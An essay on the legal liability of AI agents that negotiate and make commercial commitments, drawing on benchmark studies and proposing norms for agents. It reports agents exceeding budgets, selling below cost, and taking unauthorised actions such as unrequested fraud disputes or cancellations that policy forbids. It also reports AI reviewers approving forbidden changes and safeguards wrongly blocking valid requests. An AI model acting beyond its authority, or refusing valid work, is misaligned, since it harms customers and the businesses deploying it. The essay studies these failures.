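The most direct test of whether AI agents exceed their budgets is now dated. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine models as buyers and sellers of real products, including phones, cars and houses. Each pair negotiated over 50 products at five budget levels, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. The researchers told buyers' agents to reject any deal above their budget and sellers' agents to reject any price below the wholesale cost.

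Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Sellers' agents sold below cost at rates from 0.31 to 7.91 per cent. Better negotiators did not always stay within budget more reliably. OpenAI's o3 negotiated best overall but exceeded its budget in 2.73 per cent of cases, more often than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

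The agents exceeded only budgets that were below the list price, so they failed when the limit was an obstacle to a deal, which is when a customer most needs it to work. At the rates the stronger models achieved, a shop that could not see the limit would still be right about 97% of the time to assume that an order was within budget.

Some buyers' agents also paid more than the list price, even though they knew what it was. Often the buyer's agent had revealed its budget when the seller's agent asked, and the seller's agent had then raised its price to match. The buyer's agent misjudged whether the product was worth that price, but the customer would probably be bound because the agent stayed within its limit and knew the price it was agreeing to.

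Poor bargains are common when one side has a better model. Anthropic ran four versions of its marketplace, two of which mixed agents running the powerful Claude Opus 4.5 with agents running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. A seller who gets $38 for a bicycle worth $65 can complain that the software bargained badly, but not that it exceeded its authority.

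AI agents may also miss pricing errors because they compare too few offers. In the Magentic market, they chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and seldom chose the third. Giving them 100 search results instead of three reduced the benefit to customers by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

Neither Microsoft's experiment nor the one by Zhu and colleagues included an obvious pricing error, such as a £1,000 sofa listed at £20, so they give only indirect evidence of whether a buyer's agent would notice one. An agent that accepts the first quote without comparing it with others is unlikely to alert its deployer to an error, though this matters less if courts apply an objective standard.

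*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a more recent study of trade between businesses, notes that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In the study's tests on supply contracts, AI agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible joint gain. These results are encouraging about the quality of deals, but they do not measure compliance, because a deal can be good for both companies and still break an instruction from one of them.

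### Do customer service agents follow company policy?

The main tests of whether AI agents keep within their authority are the tau-bench family, which Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, began in 2024. In these tests, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change a business's records, but it has to follow a written policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks in the second version, tau2-bench, require the agent to refuse a request, and the others require it to make the right change. Most of the simulated customers don't try to trick the agent, so its errors are generally prompted by a request but not by pressure.

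The best current models still fail many tasks in the hardest version of the test, which is set in banking. An agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and then act on them, sometimes through more than 30 steps. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that the best model passed 25.5 per cent of tasks at the first attempt in March 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 per cent, but it passed only 20.6 per cent of tasks on all four attempts. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 per cent. Leading models regularly pass over 80 per cent of the older airline, shop and telecom tasks.

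A bank's AI agent can fail a task by refusing a valid request or leaving a job unfinished. Neither commits the bank to anything, so a failure rate of one half does not mean that the agent exceeds its authority half the time. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) has a similar limitation. Sixteen systems passed between 64 and 84 per cent of its 555 customer management tasks, but to pass a task, a system had to satisfy every check, including the order of its steps and the wording of its reply.

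In some failures, the agent exceeds its authority. Sierra found that many models completed the expected work and then took an extra step without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. If the bank acts on a dispute the customer never requested, it may have to sort out a claim against an innocent shop.

A separate compliance score is more useful to lawyers than the pass rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists customer-service violations such as refunding more than the customer paid, applying the wrong discount and letting a customer talk the agent out of company policy. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model passed 79.5 per cent of the airline tasks but scored 0.936 out of 1 for compliance, so many of its failures were probably not violations. Thirteen other compliance scores in Princeton's *Benchmark*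 ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

Princeton used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because the others had faults. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy barred it from cancelling. Older airline scores are therefore unreliable, and 26 tasks are too few to measure small differences between models reliably.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) comes closest to measuring unauthorised acts. Im ran 2,160 simulated conversations on tau2-bench and recorded every change to the company's data. In 11.1 per cent of conversations without added safeguards, agents changed something they should have left alone. In a typical case, the agent cancels a booking at a customer's request even though the airline's policy does not allow it.

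The error rate was 19.3 per cent for the airline and 0.8 per cent for the shop. Mistakes in the airline's answer key, like those Princeton researchers found in the earlier version, could explain part of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that the rate depends heavily on the type of business. A court should therefore be wary of any expert who offers a single error rate for "AI agents".

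### How much can the deployer control?

A deployer's own work can change the error rate more than its choice of model. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, published in September 2026, tested how well AI models could build customer service agents from a simulated company's records. The best agent that a model built alone passed 23.9 per cent of the tests, compared with 82.2 per cent when an engineer who knew the business well worked with the same class of model. The models working alone often missed rules because they read few files and asked the client hardly any questions.

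This evidence is relevant to negligence. If a furniture shop lets software build its sales agent overnight and never tests it, a customer could argue that the shop skipped the step that prevents most errors. The shop could reply that no company gets perfect results, but that is a weak defense when the gap is 58 percentage points.

Im tested three safeguards against forbidden changes: checking the evidence before a change, asking the agent to correct a rejected change, and stopping the conversation so that a person could take over. They did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, whether used separately or together. In the conversations Im traced, the safeguards blocked valid requests because the summary they were given left out facts such as the order's status.

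Many companies use another AI model to review their agents' conversations, and Im's results suggest that such reviews can be badly misleading. Human reviewers had confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations. The standard AI reviewer approved at least 10 of them, and a stronger one approved six. When given the policy document, the stronger reviewer caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations.

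A simple program that compared the recorded change with what the task allowed caught all 11. A real company cannot copy this check exactly, because it has no list of the correct outcome for each conversation. But it can block the most expensive errors at the checkout and have people review a sample of conversations.

### Do people trust AI agents that trade for them?

Project Deal surveyed the people the agents had traded for. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. Respondents were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06.

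The participants Haiku represented evidently did not notice that it had got them worse prices. Customers may therefore not learn from experience when to distrust an AI agent, because they rarely see the deal that a better one would have made. However, the survey is weak evidence about the general public, because the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude and were trading with colleagues. They were also rating agents that acted for them, whereas most disputes about reliance concern a business's agent. The survey provides little evidence for or against the German judges' view that many people particularly trust computer-generated answers.

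### Does a high error rate make reliance unreasonable?

A customer cannot infer from AI agents' overall error rate how likely it is that a particular promise was unauthorised. This weakens the argument that, if AI agents often exceed their authority, a sensible customer should know this and check what the agents offer. The Hangzhou court made a similar argument about a general-purpose chatbot.

Suppose a furniture shop's AI agent has 1,000 conversations a month. It grants 220 discounts of 10 per cent, 20 of them to customers who do not qualify, and four discounts of 80 per cent, which the shop never allows. The agent therefore makes an unauthorised promise in 2.4 per cent of its conversations. A 10 per cent discount has a 91 per cent chance of being authorised, while an 80 per cent discount has none. Customers can see the size of the discount, which is a much better guide to whether an offer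 is authorised than the overall rate of unauthorised promises.

The customer also cannot look up how often the shop's agent makes errors, and published tests of other companies' agents are a poor substitute because results differ so much between an airline and a shop. A high error rate that appears only in the shop's records should therefore not defeat the customer's claim, though a prominent notice that the agent had recently given wrong discounts might.

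Human shop assistants also misquote prices, and customers may still rely on them. Experiments on AI agents seldom include people doing the same job, so they rarely show whether an AI agent is a worse guide to a shop's intentions than an employee.

For ordinary promises, frequent errors are a better reason to hold the deployer liable than to blame the customer, because the deployer can test the agent, limit what it can offer and treat the remaining errors as a cost of doing business. This reasoning does not help a customer who spent an hour getting a concession out of the agent.

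Unlike a shopper, a large merchant that deals with customers' AI agents may have its own figures on how often their orders lead to complaints. If one in nine orders from a particular shopping agent led to a complaint that it had exceeded the customer's budget, a court might expect the merchant to ask for confirmation before shipping anything expensive. A small shop that had received only two orders from that agent would have too few to notice a pattern.

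Error rates could also weaken a deployer's defence of mistake. The deployer's own test results are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score for someone else's agent, which shows only that mistakes happen. If a shop's tests showed its agent giving unauthorised discounts in 20 of 1,000 trial conversations, and the shop launched it without a limit on discounts, the shop would struggle to argue that the next unauthorised discount was an isolated error or, under article 8 of the Model Law, one it could not reasonably have expected.

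## What norms should AI agents be trained to follow when they make commitments?

AI agents should promise only what their deployers allow, and they should not deceive the people they deal with. Many disputes over chatbot offers began when an agent broke one of these norms. Deployers can prevent some of these failures with limits in their software, and developers can make them rarer by training the model differently.

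Training uses examples and feedback to make some responses more likely but cannot guarantee them, so it cannot replace the rules on who pays when an agent gets something wrong. Those rules are still a good source of norms, because they show what counterparties and deployers most often need from each other.

### Saying who is buying

Suppose a hotel's AI agent emails a furniture maker about buying 30 sofas, and the maker asks who the buyer is. The agent should answer, "I'm an AI agent acting for the Harbour Hotel." The maker can then check the hotel's credit or call its owner.

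Agency law encourages this kind of disclosure but does not require it, as Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law*. A human buyer may keep quiet about the person behind a purchase, and property companies sometimes buy land this way so that the owners don't raise their prices. But the human buyer then becomes personally liable on the contract. Riedl and Desai explain that this rule gives the seller someone to sue and the buyer a reason to be open. Nobody can sue software, so the rule has neither effect when the buyer is an AI agent, and the case for naming the deployer is stronger.

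Some bots, for example, book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and may not know whom to charge.

The drawback of naming the hotel is that a maker may quote it a higher price than it would give a family. An agent could reasonably withhold the hotel's name while it compares prices, as long as it says that it is an AI acting for someone else and gives the name before it places an order.

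### Claiming authority

A furniture shop lets its AI agent give discounts of up to 10 per cent, and a customer asks for 15. The agent should reply, "I can't agree to 15 per cent myself, but I can ask the manager." It should not say that 15 per cent is fine, or that the manager has approved it when nobody has asked her.

Training has to supply some of the restraint here that the risk of a lawsuit supplies for human legal agents.

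### Separating information from a promise

If a customer asks when her sofa will arrive, an agent can report that deliveries to her area have taken three to five days this month. An agent with no control over the delivery van should not tell her "It will be there by Friday," because that sounds like a promise.

The same norm would have helped Laura Mack in Raleigh. If the AI agent Olivia wrote the emails to her and had no power to accept a new payment date, a better reply than "works" would have been, "I've passed your request to the office. Nothing changes unless they confirm it." Mack would then have known to keep looking for the money or another apartment.

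If a shop has authorised a 10 per cent discount, its agent should promise it. The agent should not add "this is not a promise" to everything it writes, because customers would soon ignore the phrase and would have nothing to rely on when they needed an answer.

### Checking unusual terms

The law expects a counterparty to inquire when a deal looks extraordinary. An AI agent can apply much the same test before it commits its deployer. For example, if a shopper's agent finds the running shoes she wants for $145, but the checkout adds a $12-a-month membership, the agent should stop and ask whether she wants the membership.

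OpenAI designed Operator, an early agent that used websites on its user's behalf, to ask permission before any significant or irreversible step. Desai and Riedl retell a *Washington Post* reporter's account of how it still bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and delivery, without asking. The purchase was ordinary except for its price. An agent has to compare the total cost with the usual cost of such a purchase, as well as check that it is buying the right item.

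Desai and Riedl also suggest that agents explain themselves before they act, not only afterwards. For example, an agent sending a document could tell its user that it plans to pay $150 for a courier because she said the document was urgent and set no price limit. She could then set a limit before the agent pays.

### Reporting errors

Suppose the furniture shop's agent quotes £600 for a £1,000 sofa, the customer accepts, and the agent notices the error ten minutes later. The agent should alert the shop at once and write to the customer, "I may have given you the wrong price. A member of staff will contact you today, so please don't hire a van yet."

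That message could save the customer £30. It also gives the prompt notice that a seller often needs to plead mistake. But the agent should not announce that the sale is void, because lawyers may disagree about whether it is, and if the agent is wrong, it will have made a second false statement.

Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires human legal agents to pass on facts that their principals would want to know. The deployer can then decide how to respond, and may prefer to keep the customer happy. Desai and Riedl mention the founder of a large online business who used AI tools to run his website and customer service. When the software misquoted prices, he honoured the quotes and kept testing it for further errors.

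### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic’s main public statement of how it wants its models to behave. The company uses the document in training and calls it the ["final authority"] on its vision for Claude.

 

Claude's constitution rules out even white lies and forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. The reason it gives, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us".

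Counterparties benefit most from the constitution's account of good professional conduct, which includes staying within one's authority and not deceiving or harming third parties on a principal's behalf. Under the constitution, if an AI agent relays an approval it could not have given itself, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved. So if a shop's stock agent, which cannot approve discounts, tells the sales agent that the manager has agreed to 15 per cent off, the sales agent may still need to check.

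OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The value of care extends to the circumstances of everyone affected, which should include a counterparty.

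Some of the changes to OpenAI's Model Spec bear directly on authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, and should check with people when they might not endorse their own request on reflection. An August revision had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

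A less welcome change is that the rule that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions is now a "user-level" principle, which means a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this. Whether it matters for commitments depends on whom a norm protects. A hotel owner who doesn't want her agent to ask about purchases under £500 should be free to give up that protection, but she should not be free to tell the agent to pose as a human or invent a bank guarantee, because the norms against doing so protect the furniture maker.

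Both companies admit that their models do not fully follow these documents. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* page contains a similar warning. A customer who relied on a shop's chatbot because its developer had published a rule against false promises would therefore have a weak argument, unless the shop itself had advertised that rule.

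### Loyalty, law or software limits?

Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl argue that these goals leave out two central concerns of agency law, loyalty to the user and fairness to third parties. In their example, a customer tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. One shop sells it for $300, but the agent buys an identical one for $350 from another shop because the company running the agent has a deal with that shop. The agent stayed within the budget and bought what the customer asked for, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

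Loyalty training has to specify whose interests the agent serves. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec included an example in which a shop's assistant declined to sell a competitor's product and offered to describe the shop's own. That is proper conduct for a shop's agent, but it would be disloyal in a product marketed as the customer's personal shopper, and both could use the same underlying model.

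Desai and Riedl also expect ordinary software to provide much of the control over AI agents. Agents usually buy things through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange requests and can require a login and a valid means of payment. Even a badly trained agent cannot exceed its user's credit limit if the bank declines the payment. Others would go further and rely mainly on signed mandates and contracts to define an agent's authority. If a customer persuades a chatbot to offer an 80 per cent discount, the checkout software can still reject it.

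This approach works poorly for the many commitments that consist only of words. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that an agent may negotiate and make promises before anything reaches an API. The Raleigh emails involved no payment that software could have blocked. A filter or an employee might have caught the word "works", but a better-trained agent would not have written it.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when their principals tell them not to. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would commit crimes for the people they serve. They also argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

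This would deal well with fraud. A shop's agent should refuse to invent a rival bidder, even if the shop wants it to. It is less helpful for ordinary contract law, much of which determines who pays without forbidding anything. Suppose the hotel no longer needs the sofas it ordered and would rather pay the maker's lost profit than take them. An agent trained never to break a contract would refuse to cancel. A more useful agent would tell the owner what cancelling is likely to cost and let her decide.

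These approaches work best together. Software should enforce limits on money, because it applies them every time. Training should govern what the agent says, with the law as a limit on what any deployer can ask of it.

### Can an agent be loyal and honest?

An AI agent can usually keep a secret without lying. Suppose a shop asks £1,000 for a sofa but will accept £800. Its AI agent offers £900, and the customer asks whether that is the lowest price. "Yes" would be false, and "No, I can go down to £800" would reveal the shop's limit. The agent can instead say, "£900 is my offer, and I don't discuss our limits."

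An AI agent has to refuse to answer every time a customer asks whether it has reached its limit. If it truthfully said "yes" when it had and refused only when it hadn't, customers would soon learn that a refusal meant it still had room to move.

Human negotiators have more freedom. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may say that a client will not take less than $50,000 when the client would take $40,000, because people do not ordinarily treat statements about an acceptable settlement as statements of fact. Deployers could argue that their agents need the same freedom to avoid losing money to people who bluff.

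Bluffing does limited harm among lawyers because both sides expect it. A customer buying a sofa may not know which of an agent's statements to discount, and training a model to bluff about prices might make it more likely to lie about stock or delivery. A stricter standard that forbids bluffing seems better, especially as the agent can always decline to answer.

Silence is harder to defend when it makes something the agent has said misleading. If the shop's agent has described a sofa as in excellent condition and then finds a record of water damage, it needs to correct the description. It should do so even if the shop has told it not to mention the damage, because the customer would otherwise be relying on a statement that the agent now has reason to think is false.

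### When the rules change at the border

A norm that works in one country may be too weak in another. Suppose the hotel's agent negotiates with a German factory for two months, assures it that an order is certain, and then buys from someone else. Under German law, a party that creates justified confidence in a future contract and then breaks off negotiations without good reason may have to pay for the other side's wasted preparations. In England, by contrast, the House of Lords in *Walford v Miles* (1992) refused to recognise a duty to negotiate in good faith.

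An agent cannot always work out which country's law applies, since the parties may dispute that too. When the stricter rule adds little burden, the agent can follow it everywhere. Telling the factory that nothing is certain until the hotel signs has little downside for the hotel in England and protects it in Germany.

Agents should not follow the strictest country's rule on everything, because that could give customers rights, delays and warnings that their own legislature had decided against, and because some countries' laws contradict each other. The deployer should instead set some rules for each market, such as those on returns or cancellation. The agent should then assure people that a contract is binding or cancellable only if the deployer has given it that information.

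### How often should an agent ask?

Desai and Riedl point out that an agent which confirms every action will frustrate its users. Constant confirmation can also cost a business more than the errors would. The furniture shop's agent, for example, wrongly grants 20 of its 220 monthly discounts of 10 per cent, as well as four discounts of 80 per cent. If the shop honours these 24 discounts, and all are on £1,000 sofas that the customers would have bought at full price, the 20 small errors cost it £2,000 and the four large ones cost £3,200.

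An employee could approve the four large discounts in a few minutes, which is worthwhile. Approving the 220 small ones could cost more than the £2,000 it saves. At three minutes each, they would take 11 hours, or £165 at £15 an hour. If one in 20 of the 200 customers who qualify gives up while waiting, the shop loses ten sales that would each have earned £250 after the discount, which brings the total cost to £2,665.

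The shop should therefore require approval for large discounts and let software check who qualifies for small ones. Training matters most for cases no one thought to write a rule for, such as a customer who asks for a free replacement in five years' time. An agent is also more useful if it can keep working while it waits for approval, for example by reserving the sofa until the manager replies.

### A $2,000 laptop for $20

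Suppose a design studio in Ohio tells its AI agent to buy a particular new laptop for up to $2,100. Four shops charge about $2,000. A fifth lists the laptop at $20, with no mention of damage or a sale.

The agent should check whether the $20 is something other than the full price of the laptop, such as a deposit, a monthly payment or the price of a carrying case. If the listing really offers the laptop for $20, the price is almost certainly a mistake, and the agent should not place the order without pointing this out.

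The studio loses less than it seems if the agent doesn't order. Ordering would appear to save $1,980, but a seller can usually void a sale if the buyer had reason to know the price was wrong. If shops cancel 19 out of 20 such orders, the average saving is $99. The studio would also have to wait for a laptop that would probably never arrive, and the shop might close the studio's account or sue to get the laptop back. Even an agent acting only in the studio's interests would have little reason to order.

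The agent should then tell the studio, "One shop lists this laptop at $20. That is probably an error, and the shop could cancel the order. I can buy it elsewhere for $1,990 or ask the shop to confirm." If the studio chooses to ask, the agent should put the question to a person, because an automatic reply may repeat the wrong price from the same database. If an employee with authority over prices confirms that the $20 price is a promotion, the agent can buy the laptop.

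Suppose instead that the studio's owner replies, "Order ten before they notice." A law-following agent might place the order, because the law of mistake lets the shop undo the sale but does not generally forbid the order. A norm against exploiting obvious mistakes therefore has to go further than the law. The agent could offer to send the order with a message saying that the price looks wrong. If a person at the shop reads the message and ships the laptops anyway, the shop has made its own choice. If nobody will read it, the agent should decline to place the order.

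The owner could object that human shoppers take such chances all the time and that her software should not overrule her. The new Model Spec partly supports this objection, since it warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for a person's. But that warning concerns decisions about the person's own interests, and this norm protects the shop. AI agents also change the scale of the problem. In Singapore, 784 people ordered underpriced printers over five days, while shopping agents working for a million customers could find the same error within minutes.

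Reporting the price weakens the owner's legal position if a court counts only what she actually knew, because the agent's warning proves that she knew about the mistake. That is a poor reason to train agents to withhold such information from their users.

An agent can accept most bargains without asking whether the price is a mistake. At $1,340, a third below the usual price, it should just buy the laptop. At $700 it should probably ask, because a new laptop at that price could be a clearance offer or an error.

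### How training changes what people can expect

The legal test is what a counterparty could reasonably expect, which depends partly on how AI agents usually behave. Suppose almost every shop's AI agent gets a person's approval before taking more than 20 per cent off. A customer who receives a 30 per cent discount can then reasonably assume that someone approved it. A shop that has switched off the approval step may have to honour the discount, because the customer relied on what such agents normally do.

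If most agents instead offer discounts that their shops refuse to honour, the same customer looks careless for believing the offer, and even a shop with a reliable agent will find it harder to make promises that people trust. The legal test is the same in both cases, but the customer's chance of winning depends on how developers have trained other agents.

This makes the argument circular, because developers may look to the law to decide what their agents should do, while courts look at what agents do to decide what the law should protect. It could also reward bad conduct, because the more often agents break commitments, the weaker each disappointed customer's claim becomes.

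Courts can avoid this circularity by asking what customers are entitled to expect as well as what usually happens, as they have in negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. A court could say the same of an industry whose agents routinely made promises without checking them.

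Riedl and Desai see an opportunity for developers to reduce their liability through good practice. They cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including measures against counterfeit goods. They say no law required eBay to help brands in this way, but these efforts helped it win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. They also imagine statutes that would protect companies whose agents passed rigorous tests.

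Such protection makes sense for a developer accused of negligence, but it would be harder to justify for a shop that wants to withdraw its own agent's promise. eBay had not sold the counterfeits itself, whereas the shop is a party to the deal. The customer's loss is also the same however well the agent did in its tests.

AI agents could also change expectations much faster than people do. Commercial customs usually develop among thousands of traders over many years, but a few developers supply the models behind many agents, so one update could change how those agents handle discounts within weeks. A café owner who learned in spring that her supplier's agent always checks large discounts with a manager might be wrong by autumn and have no way of noticing. If the supplier changed the model without telling her, the supplier should probably bear the loss.
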